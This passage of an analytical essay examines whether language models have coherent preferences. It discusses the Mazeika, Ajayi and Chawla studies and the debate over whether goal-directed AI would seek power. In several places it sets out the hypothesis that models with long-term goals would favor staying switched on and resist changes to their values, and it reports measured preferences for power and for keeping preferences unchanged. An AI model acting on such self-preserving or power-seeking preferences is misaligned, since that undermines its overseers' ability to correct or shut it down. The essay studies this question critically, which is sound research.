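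In the same AI Impacts discussion, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody has explained what the internal preferences of a real agent are. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of too much damage, but a surgeon couldn't design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a score with those properties would still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it would, if it worked, but thought that using utilities to reason about the design of advanced AI was more like designing the liver.

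Ngo also noticed that Grace defines preference in terms of behavior. In a footnote, she suggests that a preference tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But an agent that protects a forest in one situation and burns it down for no reason in the next doesn't meet this definition, whereas the trivial utility function fits whatever the agent does.

### Fernandez's reply

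To rule out the trivial function, Ronny Fernandez instead proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing the expectation of some utility function. We could predict a chess program by working through its code on paper, but it is usually easier to ask what we would do if we wanted to win. Treating the twitching robot as a maximizer doesn't help us predict it, because we have to know what it does before we can write down its utility function.

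One version of the idea measures the length of the shortest computer program that predicts the behavior. Suppose the robot chooses between twitching and lying still a thousand times, with no pattern. Listing its choices takes about 1,000 bits. Specifying the trivial utility function also takes about 1,000 bits, because it has to single out one history from 2<sup>1000</sup>. The program then needs extra code to find the action that maximizes it, so using the utility function doesn't make the program shorter. A chess program's utility function, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is very short, and together with the rules of chess it helps predict moves in many games.

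Fernandez expects most systems whose behavior we can best predict from their goals to seek computing power and try to survive. If all we know about a system is its goal, our best guess is that it will do what we would do in its place, and with most goals we would do both. He also expects that we will best predict most systems more intelligent than us from their goals.

Shah answered that this proves too much. Some of his relatives have little technical knowledge, and their best model of their laptops is that the laptops are pursuing goals. That model reflects how little the relatives know about laptops, and it gives them no reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world. He added that the proposal was compatible with his own view, because he had wanted people to base arguments for AI risk on goal-directedness rather than on utility maximization.

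The laptop objection works against the version about which model is easiest for a particular person to use. It is weaker against the version about program length, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on what its owner knows. But no general method can find the shortest program for any given behavior. In practice we would have to compare the predictions of particular models, after seeing a good deal of the system's behavior. Fernandez sensibly describes what it would mean for an AI to be goal-directed, but he offers little argument for the further claim that most very intelligent systems will fit that description.

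Training gives one reason to expect goals of some sort. Reinforcement learning on long tasks discourages both going in circles and arbitrary preferences for particular histories, since a system with either would score badly. Shah doesn't deny this, and it is the kind of premise he asked for, one about how people train AI.

### How elicited preferences fill the gap

The preference studies of 2025 seem to supply what Shah said was missing. Mazeika and colleagues asked about outcomes that were states of the world, not whole histories. They wrote the descriptions before the model answered, so they couldn't redefine the outcomes afterward to fit its choices.

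Coherence over a fixed list of outcomes is therefore a demanding property. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so a model choosing between the outcomes in each pair could answer in 2<sup>45</sup> (about 35 trillion) ways. Only 10! (about 3.6 million) of these patterns contain no cycle, so a model that answered at random would produce a consistent ranking about once in ten million attempts. By contrast, all eight of the twitching robot's sequences counted as coherent.

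The answers may also pass Fernandez's test. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs. If a hundred numbers, one for each outcome, can predict nearly all the model's choices, the utility function is a much shorter description than a list of the answers. It could also predict answers to questions that haven't been asked yet.

This allows a better argument for risk than the one Shah attacked. It starts from the observation that language models rank states of the world, and that more capable models do so more consistently, instead of deriving goals from intelligence. If these rankings influence what the models do, then the models have goals in Grace's sense, at least weakly. Pressure toward coherence, for example from training on long tasks, would then tend to strengthen those goals. If some of the goals concern the distant future, Turner's result gives a reason to expect that many of those would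 favor the model staying switched on and keeping its options open.

A comment in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* suggests that even training a model to be helpful and honest implicitly gives it a preference for staying that way. A model with preferences about its future conduct has some reason to resist changes to that conduct, though other concerns may override that reason.

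Defenders of the argument can also answer Ngo. Researchers can avoid explaining behavior by preferences inferred from that same behavior if they estimate a model's preferences from a questionnaire and then use them to predict what it does in a different task. A successful prediction would be evidence that something in the model shapes both its answers and its behavior in the task.

### The remaining assumption

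All of this depends on the word "influence". The argument assumes that the ordering that answers the questions also selects actions.

Suppose Ana has a friend, Ben, who knows her tastes perfectly and can say which of any two ways of spending an evening she prefers. His answers are complete and transitive, and they concern states of the world, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how Ben spends his own evenings. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value, and it could answer preference questions the way Ben answers questions about Ana.

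Someone may object that Ben is answering for Ana, whereas researchers ask the model for its own preferences. That difference is real, but a model could be giving the answer it has learned a helpful assistant would give. The objection is stronger if the model keeps the same assistant character when it writes code or drafts a report. An assistant that says it cares about forests may also act as if it does, whether or not the model has preferences beyond the character's. It would be enough for step 3 if the character's preferences reliably guided the model's actions.

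The assumption predicts that a model will tend to choose the action with the highest expected utility according to *u*, the utility function estimated from its answers. Suppose *u* assigns 10 to saving a forest and 4 to saving a painting. The model is drafting advice for a foundation that can afford to save only one, and its instructions leave the recommendation open. One draft would give the forest a 60 percent chance of getting the money and the painting a 40 percent chance, and another would reverse the odds. The first has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 and the second 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, so the model should tend to write the first.

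If it doesn't, the reason may be that it doesn't realize its draft could affect the decision, or that it cares more about giving balanced advice than about either outcome. In both cases *u* could still guide its behavior elsewhere. The more serious possibility is that *u* describes only how the model answers preference questions and has no effect on anything else it does. Some other utility function would still fit all its behavior, as one fits the twitching robot's, but that function would give us no reason to expect the model to seek power.

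## Forced-choice studies of coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities like those of the forest and the painting by asking language models to choose between short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes. The outcomes included the model receiving a kayak, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. The 23 models ranged from Qwen2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Llama 3.1 405B and proprietary systems such as GPT-4o. All were chat models from 2024 or earlier, so they are well behind the models of 2026.

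The researchers asked a model each forced-choice question twenty times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, because some models favor one letter. A model that always answers A picks each outcome ten times, which counts as an even split.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked each model about 8,965 of them, or 7 percent. A program picked many of these pairs as it went along, favoring those whose outcomes seemed about equally good or had rarely come up. The researchers checked the results on other pairs drawn at random.

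### From answers to utilities

The study then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, to the answers. This is a random utility model: each option has a score plus random error, and the agent picks the option with the higher total. Each outcome *o* has an average utility μ(*o*) and a standard deviation σ(*o*), which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The errors follow a bell curve, so the probability of picking *x* over *y* is

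P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Suppose a horse has an average utility of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a kayak has an average of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The averages differ by 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The probability of choosing the horse is therefore Φ(0.8), or about 0.79, so the language model should pick it in about 16 of 20 answers. If both standard deviations were half as large, the probability would be Φ(1.6), or about 0.95, and the model should pick the horse in about 19 of 20.

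Fitting means adjusting 500 averages and 500 standard deviations until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. The formula gives *x* a probability above 50 percent whenever *x* has a higher average than *y*, and averages can't form a cycle. A language model whose majority choices are full of cycles will therefore fit badly. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's majority choices on new pairs. When they fitted utilities to coin flips, the figure was 50.3 percent.

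The formula assumes that inconsistent choices are noise, because it gives each outcome a single average utility and treats any inconsistency as random error around it. Some checks support this assumption for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, or placed them after a software task. However, later work found that the rates at which models trade some lives for others change with the context.

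### The trends

The researchers compared each measure of coherence with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The figures below are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. For error and cycle rates, a negative correlation means that models with higher exam scores were more coherent.

| Measure | February 2025 | NeurIPS version | Step it could bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
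| Fit of the utility function | −0.77 (prediction loss) | 0.76 (accuracy on new pairs) | 2 |
| Decisiveness | 0.80 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Cycles | −0.79 | −0.79 | 2 |
| Expected-utility error on lotteries | −0.91 | −0.87 | 2 |
| Instrumentality error | −0.66 | −0.56 | 3 |
| Top-rated option chosen in free text | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3 |

All six trends remained after the revision. The weakest is now instrumentality, whose correlation with MMLU scores is 0.56, so differences in those scores account for about 31 percent of the variation between models. The 23 models provide fewer than 23 independent cases, since many belong to the Llama and Qwen families.

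*Decisiveness* is the share of the twenty answers that went to the more popular outcome, averaged over pairs. GPT-4o scored 90.3 percent. Random answers would score about 59 percent, because twenty coin flips rarely split evenly.

The paper puts the cycle rate below 1 percent for the largest models, but its figure for GPT-4o is higher. The NeurIPS version gives the logarithm of that rate as −1.61, which is about 2.5 percent if the base is 10, as in the paper's plot. On the same scale, random answers produce cycles in 33 percent of triples. Coin flips should give 25 percent, so the paper may count ties differently. The drop is large from either baseline, but a model could produce it just by having each answer agree with a fixed ranking 97.5 percent of the time, since the formula *p*(1 − *p*) then gives cycles in about 2.5 percent of triples.

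For the lottery test, the researchers treated each gamble as another option, estimated its utility from the model's choices, and compared that with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. If $100 has a utility of 1.2, getting nothing has 0, and a coin flip between them has 0.5, the flip's expected utility is 0.6 and the error is 0.1. The error also fell for gambles with unstated odds. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be an average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners.

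An agent could maximize expected utility perfectly and still show errors on this test. The spacing between Thurstonian utilities comes from how reliably the model picks one option over another, whereas the spacing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem comes from choices between gambles, so errors would appear if the two spacings differed. But a model that ignored the odds and placed every gamble halfway between its two outcomes would get a perfect score on 50–50 lotteries.

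### Means, ends and power

The instrumentality test measures whether a model values some states because they lead to others. It uses 20 short scenarios. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he does, he has a 70 percent chance of promotion and a 30 percent chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20 and 80 percent. Suppose promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1. Working hard should then be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and not working hard should be worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The instrumentality error measures how far a model's utilities for the two choices and two outcomes are from the nearest set of values in which each choice equals the expected value of its outcomes.

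When the researchers used unrealistic odds, with hard work making promotion less likely, the errors were much higher and no longer fell as MMLU rose. Mazeika and colleagues take the original trend as a sign of emerging goal-directed planning. But the four states describe Bob's career, and anyone who knows that hard work tends to lead to promotion, and that people like being promoted, would value them in roughly this way without planning anything.

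In the free-text test, models answered open questions, such as which painting in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60 percent of the time. The ranking therefore carries over, at least partly, from single-letter answers to free-text ones, though the choices are still hypothetical.

A retraining experiment gives some further support for this. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer forced-choice questions like a simulated assembly of American citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The share of free-text answers that named the model's top-rated option fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. We would expect this if changing the model's letter answers also changed its free-text answers, but some options may have been top-rated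 both before and after the training. Both free-text percentages are also fairly low.

A few results bear on step 4, which concerns power and resistance to correction. The researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and correlated the scores with the models' utilities. In the February version, more capable models had a slightly stronger preference for non-coercive power (a correlation of 0.33 with MMLU). In the NeurIPS version, that correlation is 0.12, and the paper describes the preference as moderate and unrelated to scale. More capable models had a weaker preference for coercive power, with a correlation of −0.64.

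The result on correction is evidence in the other direction. The researchers described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, again with a correlation of 0.64. The paper adds that this does not mean today's models actively resist changes to their values.

### What a forced choice hides

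None of these measures shows whether a model's preferences are complete. A model that must answer A or B can't report a preferential gap such as the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but an agent can have either one without the other. An agent that is indifferent among all 500 outcomes has complete preferences, yet it should split its answers evenly. If the owner of the egg always took the lighter object when she couldn't decide, she would be perfectly decisive but still have the gap.

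In an example from the NeurIPS version, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered A whichever option was listed first. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering A is how GPT-4o expresses indifference. They also found that averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit better for many models, as we would expect if giving the same letter in both orders meant that a model preferred neither outcome.

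But an agent with a gap between the money and the car could behave the same way. The two explanations predict different responses to a small increase in the money. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,100. If it had a gap, it might go on answering A in both orders until the sum was much larger. A jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too big to tell the explanations apart, but a series of smaller steps could, using the same A-or-B format. Until someone runs that test, the results don't establish whether the models have the incomplete preferences that Thornley showed can be safe from exploitation.

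### Exam scores, size and training

The paper describes its trends as emerging "with scale", but its plots compare coherence with scores on the MMLU exam, which often don't track model size. Among the tested models, Llama 2 13B scores lower on MMLU than Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. Llama 3.3 70B scores higher than Llama 3.1 70B, although they are the same size.

Models with higher scores tend to be newer as well as larger, and their developers usually trained them on more text and post-trained them more carefully. Any of these differences could make answers more coherent. Preference training is an obvious candidate, and all 23 models had been through some form of post-training. A better test would vary size while keeping the training recipe the same, or follow one model from pretraining through each later stage.

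Better comprehension could explain most of the trends too. MMLU questions have lettered options, so doing well on them takes some of the same skills as answering preference questions consistently. Favoring one letter produces even splits, which lower a model's decisiveness. The paper reports that this bias is rarer in larger models, which may account for some of the rise in decisiveness.

A control experiment would help to separate comprehension from preference. The researchers could give the same 23 models the names of two rivers and ask which is longer, again with A or B as the only answers. The stronger models would presumably be more decisive and have fewer cycles, and their answers would fit a single scale better, but this would not be evidence that they had goals about rivers. The preference trends would support goals over comprehension as an explanation only to the extent that they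 were stronger than the river trends or different in kind.

### Learning what people value

Unlike questions about rivers, questions about preferences have no correct answers, so a critic of the comprehension hypothesis can ask what the models are getting better at. Most likely, they are learning what people generally consider good.

One reason to think so is that the utilities of more capable models are more alike. Among models with similar MMLU scores, the spread of utilities shrank as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If each model were developing its own goals, it would be surprising if models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba ended up with similar ones. The similarity is less surprising if the goals came from preference training, because all three companies train their models to be helpful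 assistants. The similarity is therefore stronger evidence against idiosyncratic goals than against goals in general.

A second reason comes from the study's work on politics. The researchers told a model that it was a politician and asked it the usual questions. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The model was answering for each politician as Ben did for Ana. One model can answer for several people with different preferences, and we wouldn't conclude that it holds all of those preferences itself.

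The defender's best reply is that the utilities also appear inside the models. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads a value from a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility while the model processed a description of that outcome alone. The probe did little better than chance on Llama 3.2 1B, but on Llama 3.3 70B it was almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. This makes it less likely that the model generates each answer ad hoc. But to answer for Ana, Ben must also have some internal record of how much she likes each evening. The probe shows that the model represents how good an outcome is, but not whether that representation influences what the model does elsewhere.

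### Outcomes that improve in small steps

A model might rank a fixed list of outcomes consistently but fail to extend the ranking to slightly different outcomes. Fitting a utility function to the list does not test for this. Ajayi and colleagues did so with what they call ladders. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property. For example, a ladder about receiving a generator might run from a poor generator to an excellent one. After an audit, they kept 100 ladders.

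They then asked each model to compare all seven steps of a ladder with the same 30 statements, again with twenty answers per pair. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates. If a model prefers the original generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer a better generator to that outcome, so the win rate should never fall from one step to the next. *Strict monotonicity* is the percentage of a model's 3,000 curves in which the win rate never falls.

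The average was 59.5 percent across 16 configurations of models with reasoning switched on or off. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1 percent, and the base version of GLM-4.5, which had only been pretrained, scored lowest, at 10.1 percent. The base model's score may not be comparable with the others, because two steps with the same win rate count as a pass. The other models gave twenty separate answers, so such ties could easily occur. The researchers took the base model's preferences from the probabilities it gave to each answer, and these hardly ever tie exactly. Without the base model, the average is 62.8 percent.

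The results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 do not rise steadily with scale. The last two columns give the percentage of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| GPT-5.4 version | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
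| Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |

The middle size did best with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also in the 2025 study, scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly higher than the standard GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Three sizes are too few to establish a general pattern, and developers often train small models on the output of large ones, a practice called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate, and suggest that it may make a model's values more coherent. Their results still count against the claim that a more capable model will be more coherent by every reasonable measure.

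### A good fit with many reversals

The same models look far more coherent by another measure in the study, which compares each curve with the closest curve that moves in only one direction. On average, the closest curve accounts for 93 percent of the variation in win rates. For about 95 percent of the ladders, a step's position on its ladder also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back.

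These results are compatible with frequent reversals because a single small dip is enough to violate strict monotonicity. For example, the win rates 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90 dip once, from 0.50 to 0.45, a difference of one answer in twenty. The closest curve that never falls replaces both values with 0.475 and accounts for 99.7 percent of the variation, but the original win rates still fail the strict test.

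Each curve also has six chances to fail, one for each step up the ladder. If each step independently has probability *q* of not lowering the win rate, a curve passes with probability *q*⁶. An average pass rate of 59.5 percent then corresponds to a *q* of about 0.92, so a model could respond correctly to about 92 percent of the small improvements and still fail on about four curves in ten.

A model can also fail the test without having a preference cycle. Ajayi and colleagues introduce their test as a way to catch a model that prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A. This cycle occurs only if the win rate against B falls from above 50 percent for A to below 50 percent for the improved A. If it drops from 90 to 80 percent, the model fails the test but still prefers both versions to B, so its majority choices contain no cycle.

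The Thurstonian model allows such drops. Suppose B has an average utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and A has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The predicted win rate for A is Φ(1), or 84 percent. Now suppose improving A raises its average to 1.1 but also raises its standard deviation to 1.2, perhaps because its description is longer or stranger. Its predicted win rate falls to Φ(1.1 / 1.44), or about 78 percent. The improved A wins less often, even though a single utility function with random error describes every choice.

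The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Random triples from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid impacts mostly contain outcomes far apart in utility, so occasional errors seldom produce a cycle. Neighboring steps on a ladder are close in utility, so errors there often change the order. In July 2026, researchers studying models' economic choices similarly found few cycles but sensitivity to irrelevant features of the question.

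### How much the strict test shows

The simplest defense of the models is that neighboring steps are sometimes too similar to tell apart. Ajayi and colleagues reply that models recognize the intended order, since they pick the better of two steps on a ladder 97.3 percent of the time on average when comparing them directly. But that figure covers all 21 pairs of steps, including the best against the worst. If all the errors were in the six neighboring pairs, models would get about 9 percent of those wrong (2.7 × 21 / 6), which is roughly the error rate needed to explain the average result.

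This defense doesn't work for every model. GPT-5.4 without reasoning picked the better step 99.0 percent of the time, so it got at most 3.5 percent of neighboring pairs wrong. It would have to get about 14 percent wrong to explain its strict monotonicity of 41.3 percent. For this model, the comparisons with outside statements seem to conflict with its direct choices.

The ladders may also vary in more than the intended property. Part of the audit used GPT-5.5 to look for other changes between neighboring steps. Only 9 of the original 146 ladders passed this check outright, and the researchers kept inconclusive ones unless there was strong evidence against them, so at least 91 of the final 100 were inconclusive. Any such changes make it harder to attribute a dip to the property the ladder was supposed to vary. They are less of a problem for testing coherence, because a model that prefers one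 step to another all things considered should keep that preference when it compares each with a third outcome.

A model can also get a high score without responding to the improvements. If it prefers saving a species to every version of the generator, the generator's win rate is zero at all seven steps and the curve passes. This preference is coherent, but it makes the test easy to pass. Among the 16 configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict monotonicity but also the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend, at 58.0 percent. Its average win rate hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top. Some of its lead in monotonicity may come from firm choices between very unequal outcomes.

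The same doubt applies to the gains from reasoning. In every size of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered the percentage of curves with a significant upward trend. The gains may come partly from models ordering the steps better and partly from models becoming so decisive that more curves are flat. With reasoning, strict monotonicity rose only slightly in Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, and it fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent in GLM-4.5.

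A better measure would leave out curves on which a model always makes the same choice and weight each remaining dip by its size. This would separate small errors between similar options from large reversals, which matter more for the risk argument. An agent that occasionally picks the slightly worse of two generators loses very little, and step 2 requires only that capable agents look approximately like expected-utility maximizers.

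### Does uneven failure rule out noise?

Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures aren't random error, because random error would be spread evenly across topics and these failures are concentrated in certain ones. With reasoning on, models averaged 89 percent strict monotonicity on life and species, but only 43 percent on religion and 39 percent on personal freedom. They suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which are sharper about religion than about whether species should survive.

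Their explanation is plausible, but the inference against noise doesn't follow. Random error changes a choice more often when the options are close in utility. Suppose the combined error has a standard deviation of 1 in every topic. If two outcomes differ by 2 in average utility, the model picks the worse one about 2 percent of the time. If they differ by 0.1, it does so about 46 percent of the time. So topics in which most outcomes are nearly tied will look much less coherent, even with the same error. For example, a model may value a slight improvement in a religious event much less than a slight improvement in a species' recovery.

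The topics are also unevenly represented. Of the 100 ladders, 29 are about American politics, but only four are about life and species, three about personal freedom, and one about religion. The 43 percent for religion therefore comes from seven configurations' responses to variations of a single outcome, and another religious ladder could have given a very different figure.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers could compare failure rates across topics using pairs of outcomes that are equally close in utility. If religion still did worse than life and species, a uniform error rate couldn't explain the difference. Even then, the error might be larger for some topics, since the Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own standard deviation. A language model with several preference orderings should show a more specific pattern, in which its answers change together and its answer to one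 question about religion helps predict its answers to others.

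## Tests for one noisy ordering or several

A language model with one ordering of outcomes and random error around it can show only certain patterns of inconsistency. A model with several orderings can show other patterns. Researchers can look for these patterns in how often a model picks each option over each of the others, without examining its internal activity.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

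Ordinary transitivity doesn't directly apply to a model that picks the concert over the film in only 16 of 20 answers, so decision theorists use probabilistic versions of it. Suppose a model picks *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires the model to pick *x* over *z* at least half the time. If it doesn't, its majority choices form a cycle.
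- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to pick *x* over *z* at least as often as it makes the more frequent of the other two choices.

A single noisy ordering should meet the strong condition if the errors are equally large for every outcome. The gap between *x* and *z* is at least as wide as the gap between *x* and *y* or between *y* and *z*, and random error reverses wider gaps less often.

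Now suppose a model has three orderings and picks one for each answer, with equal probability. If the orderings conflict as the rankings of Alice, Bob and Carol did, the model's majority choices form a cycle, and it makes each of those choices 67 percent of the time.

With only two orderings there may be no cycle. Suppose the model ranks Ana's evenings concert, film, home in 60 percent of its answers and home, concert, film in the other 40 percent. It always picks the concert over the film, and it picks each of them over home 60 percent of the time. Its majority choices form a consistent ranking, so someone who looked only for cycles would miss the second ordering. But the choices break strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the concert to beat home at least as often as it beats the film, which is every time.

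### What unequal errors can do

A single ordering can also break the strong condition if some outcomes have larger errors than others. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows this, because it gives each outcome its own standard deviation. Suppose the concert has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the film has 0.5 and 0.4, and staying home has 0 and 2, perhaps because the model is very unsure what an evening at home would be like. The formula then gives these probabilities:

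- concert over film: Φ(0.5 / 0.5), or 84 percent
- film over home: Φ(0.5 / 2.04), or 60 percent
- concert over home: Φ(1 / 2.02), or 69 percent

The strong condition requires at least 84 percent for the last of these. The model falls 15 points short, even though its choices reflect only one ranking plus random error. Unequal errors can't produce a majority cycle, because the averages can't form one.

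One further pattern is impossible on either reading, at least in its usual mathematical form. Suppose a model always picks *x* over *y* and always picks *y* over *z*, but picks *x* over *z* only half the time. If it were drawing from several orderings, every one of them would have to put *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, so every one would put *x* above *z*. The Thurstonian model can't produce the pattern either, because each set of randomly drawn utilities also puts the outcomes in some order. Both therefore require that

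P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

In this example the sum is 1.5. The table leaves aside flukes that come from asking each question only a limited number of times.

| Pattern | One ordering, equal errors | One ordering, unequal errors | Several orderings in fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong condition fails without a majority cycle | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
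| Majority cycle | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| *x* always beats *y*, *y* always beats *z*, *x* beats *z* half the time | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

On both readings, the order of the outcomes varies from one answer to the next. On the noise reading, it varies because the errors do. The readings differ in whether those orders scatter around a single ranking or cluster around a few distinct ones.

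### Seven models and four tasks

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. In two of the tasks, the model makes a judgment about which of two jokes is funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people in the car task come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about how self-driving cars should behave in an unavoidable crash. In the other two tasks, which have correct answers, the model picks which of two American cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

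Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs. They used four wordings, listed each pair in both orders, and labeled the items with random letters. For every set of three items, they then measured how far the choice between the top and bottom items fell short of the strong condition. In the example with two orderings of Ana's evenings, the shortfall is 40 percentage points.

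A model with one ordering would show some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers calculated each item's average win rate and fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' averages into the probability that one beats the other. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

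The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task. The researchers repeated the test on each of the eight combinations of wording and order and found an excess in all of them, so the models weren't merely giving different answers to different versions of the question. The size of the excess varied widely. The median across the eight combinations was 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B on the Moral Machine and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but hardly matters.

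Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that the errors follow the same distribution for every item, so it doesn't justify their conclusion that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the inconsistencies. They present the result as a challenge to Mazeika and colleagues in particular, but that paper's model doesn't make this assumption and can violate the strong condition, as the example of Ana's evenings shows.

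A majority cycle would be a real problem for Mazeika's model, and the paper describes one. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But 50 items make 19,600 sets of three, and a few cycles will appear by chance where items are nearly tied. Counting the cycles and comparing the total with the number expected from one ordering with unequal errors would be more informative than one example.

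### Fitting several orderings

The researchers also tried to recover the orderings themselves. They began with the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the Thurstonian one but has a slightly different curve and errors of equal size. Each item has a score θ, and the probability of picking an item depends on the difference between the two scores. They added a share of answers, α, that the model gives by flipping a coin. Within one ordering,

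P(*x* over *y*) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e<sup>−(θ(*x*) − θ(*y*))</sup>).

The mixture version has up to five orderings, each with its own scores, α and weight. The overall probability is the weighted average of their probabilities. Suppose *x* scores 2 points more than *y* in one ordering and 1 point less in another, and α is 0.1 in both. The first ordering gives *x* an 84 percent chance of winning and the second gives it 29 percent. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, the model should pick *x* about 62 percent of the time.

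The paper summarizes the weights as an effective number of orderings. Two orderings with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 90 and 10 percent count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
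| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not settle reliably.

DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on the Moral Machine is close to the maximum of five. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered the orderings well when there were a few, but less well when there were five. The 4.89 may therefore mean that DeepSeek-R1 has many orderings, or that its answers have some other structure that five orderings can approximate.

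Human answers to the Moral Machine gave an effective number of 2.57 orderings, and these are easier to interpret. The largest has a weight of 59 percent and favors saving children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26 percent, favors saving doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the larger human one. Gemma 3 12B's orderings resemble neither, and one of them favors saving pregnant women but sacrificing children and babies in strollers.

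A mixture of orderings has more adjustable numbers than a single ordering, so it always matches the pairs it was fitted to at least as well. To test whether it also predicts better, the researchers set aside a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted both to the rest, and predicted the choices on the pairs set aside. The mixture predicted at least as well as the single ordering in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and on half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities. Five of the seven language models appear to have more than one ordering for jokes, but including the extra orderings hardly improves predictions of their choices.

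This comparison also leaves out the most relevant competitor, a Thurstonian model with unequal errors. With 50 items, that model would have about 98 adjustable numbers, compared with 49 for a plain Bradley-Terry model and about 250 for the five-part mixture. These results don't show whether it would predict the missing choices as well as the mixture does. The simulated data don't help either, because the researchers generated them from the mixture model and never checked whether the method would wrongly find several orderings in data produced by one ordering with unequal errors.

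### Several rankings of American cities

The previous section suggested a control experiment in which models would say which of two rivers is longer. The questions about city populations are nearly the same experiment, and they show how hard it is to interpret these orderings. Four of the seven models appear to have two or more rankings of American cities by population. OLMo 3 7B appears to have almost five, more than it has for the Moral Machine. Because population is a matter of fact, having several rankings of it doesn't show that a model has competing sets of values.

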